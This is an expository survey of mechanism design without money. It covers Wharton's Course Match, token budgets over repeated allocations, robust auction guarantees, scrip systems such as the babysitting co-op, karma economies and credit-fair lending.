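Larger differences between budgets can represent different entitlements. *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, by Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, gives the example of two food banks that serve populations of different sizes and have to divide a donation. An equilibrium exists for such budgets in some cases, such as when both recipients have the same preferences. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) shows that when values are not additive, even generic budgets do not guarantee an equilibrium. Students'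 values for classes are usually not additive, because some classes meet at the same time and others are worth more together.

### Course Match at Wharton

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School replaced its points auction with an approximate CEEI in fall 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the new system, which assigns about 1,700 students to up to 350 classes each semester.

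Each student rates individual classes from 0 to 100, because there may be hundreds of millions of possible schedules, too many for anyone to rank. She can also add up to 200 points for any pair of classes she especially wants to take together, or subtract up to 200 for any pair she especially wants not to combine. The software then shows her which schedules score highest, so that she can correct ratings that do not reflect what she wants.

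Second-year students get 5,000 tokens each, more than first-year students. Random tie-breakers add at most 80 tokens, or 1.6%. Envy between students with five classes is limited as long as their budgets stay within 25% of each other, and the tie-breakers keep them well within that range. Students cannot save tokens for the next semester, because that would complicate their decisions and give them a reason to misreport.

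The computer works in three stages:

1. It searches for prices with a small clearing error. From a random starting point, it tries changing all the prices together or only a few of them, and moves to the best list of prices that it has not already tried.
2. Some classes may now have more students than the room can hold. The computer takes the most overfull class, raises its price until half of the excess is gone, and repeats this until every class fits.
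3. The higher prices leave some seats empty. Students take turns to spend up to 10% more than their original budgets, but only on classes with empty seats. Second-year students go first, and within each year, those with the smallest tie-breakers go first.

Stage 1 is the hard part. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete, so there is probably no fast and rigorous algorithm for it. To find prices for spring 2014, seven rented servers searched for 48 hours. They tried about two million lists of prices and worked out students' best affordable schedules 4.5 billion times. A typical search got below Budish's theoretical limit on the clearing error after 21 steps.

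Wharton surveyed its students before and after the change, and Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Bringing Real Market Participants' Real Preferences into the Lab*, report the results:

| Students who said that the system | Last year of the auction | First year of Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| was effective or very effective | 24% | 53% |
| allowed a fair allocation of classes | 28% | 65% |

Popular classes were also spread more evenly among students. These are large improvements, but Wharton changed the system for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. Some students may just have been glad that an auction they disliked was gone.

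### How well students report their preferences

An approximate CEEI gives students the best schedule they can afford according to their ratings, which is of little use if the ratings are wrong. Market design experiments usually cannot detect this problem, because the experimenters tell participants what each good is worth to them. Budish and Kessler therefore asked Wharton students to rate real classes before the school adopted the system. They then showed the students pairs of schedules and asked which they preferred. Choosing between two schedules is easy, so a choice that contradicted a student's ratings suggested that the ratings were wrong.

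Students made many mistakes, though few large ones. The new mechanism still beat the auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness that Budish and Kessler used. The differences were modest but mostly statistically significant, and they would have been substantially larger without the mistakes. The students had nothing at stake in the experiment, so they may have rated classes less carefully than they would for a real semester.

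Students also complained that the mechanism was a black box. But men and women had differed in how much they liked the auction, and this gap disappeared with the new mechanism.

### Faster prices and remaining manipulations

The long search at Wharton made it impractical to test whether students could gain by lying, because each test requires recalculating the whole market. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a much faster method. It always adjusts all prices together, even when this temporarily increases the clearing error. At each step, it also changes individual budgets by up to 1% to make demand fit the number of seats.

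On real data from several schools, this method found prices with no clearing error in every case. Even the largest problems took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop. Wharton's second and third stages, which fix overfull classes and hand out empty seats, are therefore unnecessary. A version of the method is now in commercial use.

The faster method made it possible to search for lies that would help a student. In theory, such lies become useless as the number of students grows, but the guarantee applies only when students far outnumber the possible rankings of schedules, and no school could have that many students. Budish, Gao and colleagues instead wrote a program that starts with a student's honest ratings, raises or lowers the rating of one class at a time, and keeps any change that helps her.

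The budget adjustments turned out to be a weak point because they depend on what students report. An early version of the method tried to prevent abuse by ranking students at random and not letting anyone envy a student ranked below her, but the program could follow this rule and still reward lying. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last seat in a programming class. Ann ranks above Ben, but she wants an independent study course even more, which is free and has unlimited places. If she is honest, the program can lower her budget and give Ben the programming seat, because she prefers her independent study to his seat and so does not envy him. If she claims to prefer programming, giving him the seat would break the rule. She risks nothing by lying, since she can have the independent study anyway.

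The solution was to define envy more strictly. The computer now asks whether Ann would prefer Ben's schedule if she could add any free classes to it. She would, because she could then have both courses, so she no longer needs to lie. The table shows how many of about 500 students at one business school could gain by lying if they knew everyone else's preferences but not the random budgets:

| Mechanism | Students who could gain | Average gain |
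|---|---|---|
| Harvard's draft | 107 | 23.5% |
| New method, no rule about envy | 21 | 13.5% |
| New method, original rule | 15 | 8.5% |
| New method, stricter rule | 1 | 0.02% |

At two other schools, at most one student could gain by lying under any version of the new method, while dozens could gain in Harvard's draft. The program tried only simple lies and at first tested each on a few random draws, so it may have missed some profitable ones. But it had more information about the market than any real student would. Two of the researchers, Budish and Abraham Othman, are founding directors of Cognomos, the company that sells the software, so an independent test would be useful.

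## Running one budget over many rounds

When a designer allocates one good once, tokens do no better than a lottery. But if the good is available again tomorrow, anyone who spends a token today gives up the chance to bid it later.

### Ten days with one machine

Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine that only one of them can use each day. A day's use is worth 9 points to someone with urgent work and 1 point otherwise. Each has urgent work on half of all days, at random, and finds out only that morning. If the designer simply asked whether their work was urgent, both would always say yes. She would do just as well by tossing a coin every day, which gives each of them 25 points on average over ten days.

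Instead, she gives each of them five tokens for the ten days. Every morning, each can spend one token or none. If only one of them spends a token, that person gets the machine. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. Here is how it might go if both save their tokens for urgent days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent for Ann | yes | yes | | yes | | | | yes | yes | |
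| Urgent for Ben | | yes | yes | | | yes | yes | | yes | |
| Who gets the machine | Ann | toss | Ben | Ann | toss | Ben | Ben | Ann | toss | toss |

Each gets the machine on three urgent days when the other doesn't need it and wins half of the coin tosses, for an average of 37 points.

Ann has no reason to spend her tokens differently. Spending one raises her chance of getting the machine from 50% to 100% if Ben keeps his token, and from zero to 50% if he spends it. Either way, her expected gain is half the machine's value, which is 4.5 points on an urgent day and 0.5 on any other day.

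She may still have six urgent days, or only four, and then she has to misrepresent at least one day to match her token budget. On average she misrepresents about 12% of days, but this share falls over longer horizons because busy and quiet days even out. It is 4% with 50 tokens for 100 days and 1.3% with 500 tokens for 1,000 days.

### Linking decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, extended this idea to group decisions of almost any kind. (They credit Townsend with a special case from 1982, in which someone with an uncertain income can claim a bad year only a limited number of times.)

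Suppose a group faces K copies of the same decision, and the designer has a rule that would choose efficiently if she knew everyone's preferences. She asks each person to report a preference for every copy, but requires each preference to appear in that person's reports as often as she expects it to occur. She then applies her rule as if the reports were true.

In one example, two people vote on many issues. On each issue, a person prefers one of two options, either weakly or strongly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. With a single issue, both would claim to feel strongly, so the designer could only toss a coin when they disagreed. With many issues, the designer requires each person to report a weak preference on half of them, and each does best by choosing the issues where their preference really is weak.

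Lying does not help in the long run if the rule is efficient. Suppose Ann could gain by swapping her reports between decisions. The other participants would see the same mix of reports from her as before, so they would be no worse off on average. The designer could then have built the swap into the rule, making Ann better off without making anyone else worse off, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

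Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that in every equilibrium, everyone's average value approaches what the rule would deliver with full information as K grows. A person who is as honest as her quota allows can also secure this value whatever the others do, and groups gain almost nothing by lying together. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one bound on the number of lies was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser one.

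Linking many decisions can work even where payments fail. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, no voluntary mechanism for a single sale can make honesty the best strategy for both and also ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more. If quotas limit how often each of them can report each value over many sales, they trade correctly almost every time.

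The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across decisions and people, and that the designer knows how often each preference occurs. If Ann had urgent work on eight days out of ten, a quota of five urgent claims would force her to report three of those days as not urgent, even if she wanted to be honest.

### Turning payments into tokens

Quotas become unwieldy when people can have hundreds of different values. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2021), in *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, replace them with a budget. They convert any one-round mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses tokens. As *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes it, the designer estimates how much each person would spend if the mechanism ran repeatedly with real money, and gives her about that many tokens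 at the start.

For Ann and Ben, the designer could begin with a second-price auction. Suppose Ann's work is urgent. Half the time Ben's is not, so she wins and pays 1. The other half of the time they tie at 9, so she has an even chance of winning and paying 9. Her expected payment is ½ × 1 + ½ × 4.5 = 2.75. If her work is not urgent, her expected payment is 0.25.

The designer can charge these averages as fixed prices, whether or not Ann gets the machine. This makes the mechanism an *all-pay* auction, which *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* (2016) had already used. Ann's expected payments over ten days are 5 × 2.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 15, so she gets 15 tokens, enough for exactly five urgent reports and five others, as under the quota.

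The general argument for honesty takes two steps. In a truthful mechanism with money, no way of lying can beat honesty once payments are subtracted:

value from lying − payments when lying ≤ value from honesty − payments when honest.

With tokens, Ann cares only about the value of what she gets. But her budget equals what she would expect to pay if she were honest, so she cannot spend more than that by lying. Lying therefore cannot get her more value than honesty. Random fluctuations make this result only approximate, because someone with an unusually busy month may run out of tokens.

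Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, summarise how quickly the efficiency loss and the possible gain from lying shrink over T rounds when values come from a finite list. The average efficiency loss per round is proportional to 1/T, and the possible gain from lying is proportional to √(log T / T). Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 therefore divides the loss by 100 but the possible gain from lying by only about seven.

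The main drawback is how much the designer has to know. If she thought Ann had urgent work on three days out of ten when the true number was five, she would give Ann ten tokens, and Ann would run out. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) objects that the conversion produces complex mechanisms and requires exact knowledge of everyone's distribution of values. This somewhat overstates the problem, since the 2017 conference version needs only samples from these distributions and about twice the computation of the original mechanism. But a designer who has never run the scheme may not have samples either. For this case, *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) proposes costly audits, which check some reports after the fact.

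### Securing a share whatever the others do

The repeated first-price auction from the first section, where budgets are proportional to fair shares and winners pay their bids, needs no such knowledge.

Suppose ten labs share a telescope for 1,000 nights, and each has 100 credits. One lab has an important observation to make on 10% of nights, at random, and no use for the telescope otherwise. If the labs took turns, it would have the telescope on only about ten of its 100 important nights. It can do much better by bidding 2 credits on every important night, even if the other nine labs conspire against it:

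- The others can shut it out only by bidding more than 2. They don't know which nights matter to it, so they have to win and pay on ordinary nights too. Their 900 credits last for fewer than 450 nights.
- On the remaining 550 or more nights, the lab wins whenever it bids. About 55 of these nights are important.
- The lab's own 100 credits pay for 50 wins.

It therefore gets the telescope on about 50 of its important nights. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) proves the general result. A participant's *ideal utility* is the most she could get per round if she had no competition but could use only her fair share of the rounds. Suppose her fair share is α and all budgets together add up to one credit per round. If she bids 2 whenever her value is in the top fraction α of her possible values, she secures half of her ideal utility, minus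 an amount per round that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. She needs to know how her own values vary, but nothing about anyone else's.

The guarantee also limits how bad an equilibrium can be, because anyone who got less than half of her ideal utility could switch to this strategy. With two people, though, the guarantee may be weak. Ann's ideal utility is 4.5 points a day, and half of that is 2.25, which is less than the 2.5 she would get from coin tosses.

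### Random bids and better guarantees

No fixed bid can secure more than half. If the lab bids more than 2, it runs out of credits sooner, and if it bids less, the others can block it for longer. *Online Resource Sharing* improves on this by making bids unpredictable. On each important night, the lab picks a random bid between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41), with every amount equally likely.

Suppose the others bid b credits every night, where b is between 1 and 2.41. If the lab's share is small, their credits last for about a fraction 1/b of the nights. During that time they beat the lab with probability b/2.41, and afterwards it always wins. The fraction of important nights that it loses is therefore

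(1/b) × (b/2.41) = 1/2.41 ≈ 41%,

whatever b is. The lab keeps the other 59%. It cannot raise the upper limit of 2.41 any further, because if the others bid 1 every night, it already spends an average of one credit per important night, which is all it has.

This is close to the best possible for a participant who draws every bid from the same distribution, since no such strategy can guarantee more than 60%. No mechanism can guarantee everyone more than about 63% when the group is large. For example, if ten labs each have a 10% chance of needing the telescope on a given night, at least one needs it on only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of nights, so they cannot all get more than 65% of what they want. In simulations with up to 30 participants, everyone came close to this ceiling when all bid at random, but got 50% when all bid 2.

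*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee to 62.5% with a simpler auction. Participants only say whether they want the round, and it goes at random to one of those who ask. If k people ask, the winner pays (8/3) × k/(k + 1) credits, which is 1.33 if nobody else asked and 2 if two others did. The best strategy known for a participant is to ask whenever her value is in her top α. But if everyone does this, they end up with unspent credits and have a reason to ask more often. With equal shares, raising the prices by about 2% fixes this and makes the strategy an approximate equilibrium. The guarantee then falls to 61%, but everyone gets at least 63% if all follow the strategy.

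A participant in the original first-price auction can do better still if she adjusts her bids as she goes. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, lets them depend on how many rounds remain and on her current share of all remaining credits. With equal shares, she can secure what she would get if everyone else were a copy of her and each round went to whoever valued it most:

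(1/n) × the average of the highest of n independent draws from her own values.

For Ann, the higher of two draws averages ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 1 = 7 points, so over many days she can secure about 3.5 points a day, instead of the 2.5 from coin tosses. The lab can secure 65 of its 100 important nights, which is the ceiling for ten labs. If values have an upper limit, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows.

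Together, these guarantees imply that in any equilibrium of a long auction, no other allocation could raise everyone's value by more than 28.3%. But recalculating a strategy every night is much more complicated than bidding 2 credits.

### Goods that people keep for several rounds

Some users need a resource without interruption. A biologist who stops a gene sequencer halfway ruins the samples. But if a first-price auction lets users reserve many rounds at once, a lab could wait for a night with little demand, reserve the telescope for the next month at a tiny price, and block everyone whose important nights fall in that month.

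*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* solves this with a *reserve price*, a minimum bid per round that applies only to requests for more than one round. Let r be the reserve price, again with one credit per round in total. A participant who bids r can pay for at most a fraction 1/r of her fair share. The others can pay for at most a fraction 1/r of all rounds at that price, which leaves her the rest. She can therefore secure a fraction

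min(1/r, 1 − 1/r)

of her ideal utility. This is largest at r = 2, where it equals one half. A reserve price of 4 would guarantee only a quarter, because credits would run out too soon, and a reserve price of 1.25 would guarantee only a fifth, because blocking would be too cheap.

The proof is harder than for single nights because rounds are no longer separate. If other labs could book every second night in advance, a lab that needs two nights in a row would get nothing. The reserve price limits how many nights the other labs can take, and since they cannot foresee this lab's needs, the remaining nights are on average as useful to it as any others. *Robust Pseudo-Markets* shows that no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more than half when requests can be long, so random bids would not improve the guarantee.

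### Goods that many people can use at once

Telescope data are a *public good* because several research groups can use the same data, and this tempts groups to free-ride. Suppose the data cost 1 credit to collect, and the designer collects them whenever the groups' reports add up to at least 1, charging each group in proportion to its report. If Ann's group reports 0.6 and Ben's reports 0.8, they pay 0.43 and 0.57. If Ben's group reports 0.4 instead, it still gets the data but pays only 0.4.

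*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) converts mechanisms of this kind from money to credits. Each participant gets credits in proportion to her share. Before reporting her values, she divides them all by one constant, which she chooses so that her credits last until the end. The designer doesn't need to know how values are distributed, and the values of different participants can be correlated.

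They judge the result by the *core*. An allocation is in the core if no group of participants could take its combined share of the rounds, choose what to produce in them, and make every member better off. With proportional charges, an equilibrium comes very close to the core, but only if participants can do nothing except rescale their values. To prevent free-riding through other kinds of misreporting, the designer has to use a truthful cost-sharing mechanism that sometimes excludes people from the good. For n participants, the approximation to the core then worsens to a factor based on

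1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 1,

which is 1.9 for ten people, where zero would mean the core itself. The same number limits how much value the truthful mechanism can waste in one round, measured in units of the good's cost.

### Promising future value instead of handing out tokens

A designer can also reward honesty without currency. In a *promised-utility* mechanism, she records how much future value she owes each person. When Ann claims that today is urgent, the designer gives her a better chance of getting the machine and promises her less future value.

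Suppose people discount the future, so that a point tomorrow counts γ times as much as a point today, with γ slightly below 1. The designer has to keep her accounts consistent:

current promise = (1 − γ) × expected value today + γ × expected new promise.

The designer also has to set the new promises so that people do best by reporting honestly. If γ is 0.9 and an urgent report raises Ann's chance of getting the machine by 0.5, the designer should lower her promise to Ann by between 0.056 and 0.5 points a day. Ann would always claim urgency if the cut were smaller, and never if it were larger. The designer must also be able to keep every promise she makes, whatever people report next.

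Ann can see a token balance and decide for herself what a token is worth. A promise is an amount of her own value, which the designer calculates from everyone's distributions, and the amount she gives up by making a report can change whenever anyone's promise changes. But promises let the designer settle debts in the way that loses the least total value. If the designer owes Ben something, she can give him the machine on a day when he and Ann need it equally, so no total value is lost.

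Blanchard and Jaillet use such mechanisms to work out how small the average loss of value per round can be when people have no incentive at all to lie. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is of this order:

| Values | T rounds | Endless rounds with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution with an upper limit, at most | 1/√T | √(1 − γ) |
| A finite list of values, usually | 1/√T | √(1 − γ) |
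| Smoothly spread over a common range | 1/T | 1 − γ |
| Frequent exact ties for the highest value | 1/T | exponentially small |

Ann and Ben tie on half of all days, so they are in the last row. With a fixed end, the loss never shrinks faster than 1/T, because the designer has nothing left to promise in the final round. Blanchard and Jaillet report earlier work showing that, for two people with smoothly spread values, the loss is at least on the order of √(1 − γ) with token budgets but only 1 − γ with promises. If γ is 0.99, these are 0.1 and 0.01.

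*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies a single person whose need for a good switches between high and low over time. Under the best possible rule, efficiency falls over time, and the promises made to her may eventually mean that she never gets the good again, or always gets it. The designer also does worse when her needs persist for longer.

### Choosing the horizon, the reserve and the expiry date

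The horizon should be long enough for luck to even out. Over 100 nights, a lab that needs the telescope 10% of the time has about ten important nights, give or take three. Over 1,000 nights it has about 100, give or take nine or ten, so a fixed budget fits its needs much better. The fit depends on the number of separate needs, not the number of nights. If each project keeps a lab busy for three months, a year contains only four. Where demand is seasonal, every budget should cover whole seasons, or labs with winter projects will face different competition from labs with summer ones.

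Tokens that expire too soon undo the benefit of repetition. If Ann had to use one token in every two-day period instead of five in ten days, she would misrepresent 25% of her days instead of 12%. It is better for all tokens to expire together at the end of the horizon, when the designer issues new budgets. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) contrasts such budgets with currencies that keep circulating because users can earn them back.

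A reserve price is useful if people can book several rounds at once. The designer should set it at about twice the average number of credits per round and exempt single-round requests. Without the exemption, if users had 1,000 credits in total for 1,000 nights on a telescope, a reserve price of 2 credits per night would leave the telescope idle at least half the time.

The designer can spot trouble before the rounds end by dividing the fraction of credits a participant has left by the fraction of rounds left. A value near 1 means that she is spending at about the right pace. Suppose a lab has 20 of its 100 credits left after 300 of 1,000 nights, for a ratio of 0.29. If it paid 2 credits per win, it has won 40 nights, but it should have had only about 30 important ones, give or take five, so it has probably been bidding on nights that hardly mattered. A lab with 90 credits left after 800 nights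 has a ratio of 4.5 and is hoarding. It has missed most of its important nights and can now bid 4.5 credits on each of the 20 or so that remain, so the other labs will face high prices at the end.

When participants share the cost of public goods, overspending by some can lead others to overspend. Onyeze and colleagues point out that if the others will run out of credits early, a participant may do best to spend hers early too, because later she would have nobody to share costs with. The designer can slow this early spending by releasing credits in monthly instalments. If unspent credits stay valid until the last round, nobody has to waste them in a quiet month, but a lab whose important nights all come early will have to miss some of them.

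## Letting participants earn currency

A lab that spends a fixed budget too early has to wait for the next one. If participants can also earn currency, by working for others or letting others go first, the lab can recover sooner. The designer no longer has to issue new budgets, because the same currency keeps circulating, but she has to watch how much there is and who holds it.

### The babysitting co-op

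The best-known example is a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington. According to The Big Questions' *Nursery Tales* (2011), it had about 150 couples, who babysat for each other and paid in scrip. One unit bought half an hour of babysitting. New members got 20 units and had to return 20 when they left, so in the long run each couple had to babysit as much as others babysat for them.

*Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977) describes a babysitting co-op where this went wrong. Many couples wanted to save scrip for future evenings out, so they stayed at home and looked for babysitting work. But a couple could earn scrip only when another couple went out, so each couple that stayed at home to save also took away another couple's chance to earn. Suppose an evening out costs 8 units and every couple wants a reserve of three evenings,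 or 24 units. If there are only 20 units per couple, they can't all have that reserve, however willing they are to babysit.

The co-op had willing babysitters and parents who wanted to go out, and was short only of scrip. It tried requiring couples to go out regularly, which failed. Issuing more scrip worked, because couples with a comfortable reserve went out more, which made scrip easier to earn. But eventually there was so much scrip that most couples felt rich and saw no need to babysit, so parents who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

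The economist Paul Krugman made the story famous as a lesson about recessions in his column *Baby-Sitting the Economy*. The crucial detail for a designer is that the co-op's constitution fixed the price at one unit per half hour, as Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) points out. The extra scrip therefore could not push the price up and caused a shortage of sitters instead. The number of tokens matters a great deal when the price is fixed, but makes no difference when prices adjust, as they do in an equal-budget market.

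### Working only when the balance is low

Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, built a mathematical model of such systems. They had in mind file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, where almost 70% of users shared nothing. In each round of the model, a random member wants a service. Each of the others has some probability of being able to provide it and, if able, decides whether to volunteer. If the member requesting the service has a unit of scrip, she pays it to a random volunteer, who does the work. She gains utility γ from the service, and the volunteer loses a smaller amount, α, by providing it.

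A member follows a *threshold strategy* if she volunteers whenever she has fewer than k units and never otherwise. This makes sense because she has to work now to earn another unit, but she won't benefit from it until she would otherwise have run out. Suppose a parent gains 10 points from an evening out and loses 1 point from an evening of babysitting, and each week's delay makes a benefit worth 5% less to her. Earning another evening out is worthwhile only if she will need it within about 45 weeks, because 10 × 0.95⁴⁵ is about 1. The more units she already has, the later she will need another, so at some point she stops volunteering.

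In general, her best threshold is the largest k for which

α ≤ γ × E[δᵀ],

where δ is her discount factor for one unit of time, T is the time until she runs out if she starts with k units and uses k as her threshold, and E stands for the average over all the ways that things could go. She needs to know her own balance, but nobody else's.

If the group is large and everyone else uses a threshold, one member's choices barely affect how easily she can earn scrip, so a threshold is approximately her best reply. To find thresholds that are best replies to each other, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, start by assuming that everyone always volunteers. They work out each member's best threshold, then the best replies to those thresholds, and so on until the thresholds stop changing. In an example with 1,000 members and an average of 4 units each, members stop working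 at 20 units, or at 13 if the work is three times as burdensome. There is always a second equilibrium, in which nobody volunteers because scrip buys nothing.

### Why more currency helps until the system crashes

In a large system there is nearly always a volunteer, so a request usually fails only if the person making it has no scrip. The average gain per round is therefore about γ − α times the share of members who have at least one unit. If all members are alike and use the threshold k, the share with exactly i units settles close to

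λⁱ / (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ),

where the value of λ depends on the average balance. With a threshold of 4, this gives:

| Average balance | Members with nothing | Members with 4 units, who won't work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

More scrip means fewer failed requests, until everyone reaches the threshold and all work stops.

The crash comes sooner than the table suggests, because members lower their thresholds when scrip is easy to earn. In a longer version of their paper, Kash and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in threshold strategies where people work exists below a critical average balance but not above it. The change is abrupt because extra scrip lowers everyone's threshold, which leaves fewer people competing for work and makes scrip even easier to earn, so thresholds fall again. Below the critical balance, this process stops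 at some positive threshold, but above it, thresholds fall all the way to zero. In one example, welfare rises until the average balance reaches a point between 10.25 and 10.5 units, then drops to zero.

### Altruists, hoarders and fake accounts

Some members, called altruists, work without pay, which has the same effect as adding scrip. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, each member can fulfil 1% of requests and makes one request a day, and the effort of providing a service is a tenth of the benefit of receiving one. Just over 1,145 altruists are enough to make everyone else stop working, however large the network is. The chance that none of them can fulfil a given request is 0.99¹¹⁴⁵, or about 1 in 100,000, so the other members have almost no use for scrip. This does little harm while the altruists stay, but the network now depends on them entirely. A smaller number of altruists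 makes the other members better off, and the designer can withdraw some scrip to keep those members working.

Hoarders, who collect scrip for its own sake, have the opposite effect, so the designer should issue more scrip. They do make a crash less likely, since they are always willing to work for more. Hoarders can be very determined. Some contributors to SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers for scientific calculations, returned fake results to climb its rankings.

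Fake accounts are harder to deal with. If newcomers get free scrip, people can keep rejoining to collect it, so Kash and colleagues recommend starting newcomers with nothing. But extra accounts also make a member more likely to be chosen for paid work. Let R be her chance of earning a unit in a given round, if she is willing to work, divided by her chance of needing one. As long as there are volunteers, she gets a fraction

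(R − Rᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − Rᵏ⁺¹)

of the services she wants, or k/(k + 1) if R is exactly 1. With a threshold of 10, this is 50% when R is ½, 91% when R is 1 and 99.95% when R is 2. A second account therefore helps someone who struggles to find work, but is worth little to most members, and even a small cost of creating one should put them off.

The designer should impose this cost early, because fake accounts take work away from honest members and give them a reason to create their own. Fake accounts can also crash the system. In the example where the system crashes above 10.25 units, a supply of 9.5 is close to the best possible without fake accounts, but it causes a crash if a fifth of the members create one extra account each.

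### Karma: sharing out what the winners pay

In the co-op, whoever does the work gets the scrip. When people compete for a fast lane on a highway, nobody works for the winners, and the losers have a slower journey. In a *karma* mechanism, the designer therefore collects what the winners pay and shares it among all the participants.

Suppose ten commuters bid for a lane with room for four, and each winner pays the fifth-highest bid, as in the auctions that *To Spend or to Gain* analyses. If that bid is 5 karma, the winners pay 20 in total, which is split equally among all ten commuters. Each winner ends up with 3 karma less than before, and each loser with 2 more. The total never changes, so the auctions can continue indefinitely.

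Sharing out the payments gives people a new reason to misreport. If the commuter with the fifth-highest bid raises it from 5 to 6 and still loses, her refund rises from 2 to 2.4. People also have to learn what karma is worth while spending it. *To Spend or to Gain* proposes a bidding rule that adapts to experience, and proves it is an approximate equilibrium when many users take part in many simultaneous auctions, so any two rarely meet.

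Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested how real people use karma. They recruited 400 people online, put them in groups of 20 and gave each person 9 karma to start. In each of 50 rounds, a computer matched people in random pairs and privately told each person how many points winning would bring. In half of the groups, winning was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability, and in the rest it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. The higher bidder won and paid the bid, and the payments went back to the whole group in equal shares.

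About 90% of the participants scored more than they would have expected from coin tosses, and most of the others had stopped taking part. The median gain was 11% in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. Always giving the points to the person with more at stake would have raised scores by 33% on average in the first set of groups and 50% in the second. Perfectly rational bidders would have come very close to those gains, but the participants often bid too much when little was at stake. They did no worse when they could bid only half of their karma or nothing, so a designer can keep the bidding simple.

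These gains are partly due to the 23 people who dropped out, whose bids counted as zero. If they had all left at the start, winning against them would by itself have raised the others' scores by about 6%. But total scores also rose in 19 of the 20 groups, which wins against dropouts cannot explain. Coin tosses are also a low benchmark. Simulated players with Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas did better than the real participants, even when the quotas assumed the wrong frequency of urgent rounds. However, simulated players don't make careless mistakes.

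### Getting back what you lent

Participants can also earn credits by lending things they own. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example that we can think of as three labs that each contribute one machine to a shared pool. All three want six machine-days in total, but at different times:

| | Wants on days 1, 2, 3 | Gets under a memoryless rule | Gets with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
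| Lab A | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| Lab B | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| Lab C | 0, 0, 6 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

The memoryless rule divides the machines each day as evenly as the labs' needs allow, without taking earlier days into account. Lab C lends its machine for two days and gets nothing in return. Still, the rule is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, and Lab C does no worse than it would have alone.

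*Credit fairness* rules out this result. A mechanism is credit fair if it is possible to keep a record of credits that meets five conditions:

- A lab gains credits only when it uses less than it contributed and loses them only when it uses more, and never by more than the difference.
- If the other labs together use more than they contributed, the lender gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
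- The total number of credits never grows.
- A lab with no debt can always use as much as it contributes. A lab in debt can count on that amount minus what it owes.
- No lab gets more than its contribution plus its credit balance while another lab that wants more gets less than its own contribution plus balance.

In Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, *LendRecoup*, a lab gains one credit for each machine-day it lends and loses one for each machine-day it borrows. After two days, Lab C has 2 credits and the other labs owe 1 each. On the third day, Lab C can claim all three machines, so every lab ends up with 3 machine-days.

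But they also prove that no anonymous mechanism can be strategy-proof, credit fair and Pareto efficient at once. (*Anonymous* means that swapping the participants' names just swaps what they get.) The proof uses another example with three labs, in which one lab wants 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 machines over five days. If it is honest, it gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, for a total of 4. If it claims to need nothing on the first day, another lab borrows its machine and it earns a credit. It then gets 0, 1.5, 0, 0 and 3, for a total of 4.5. Anonymity, credit fairness and Pareto efficiency together determine both allocations, so the lie is profitable under any mechanism that has all three properties.

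A designer can have any two of the three properties. The memoryless rule is strategy-proof and efficient, and letting each lab keep its own machine is strategy-proof and credit fair. LendRecoup is credit fair and efficient. Under LendRecoup, lying never helps a lab on the same day, so to gain from a lie, the lab has to predict what everyone will need later.

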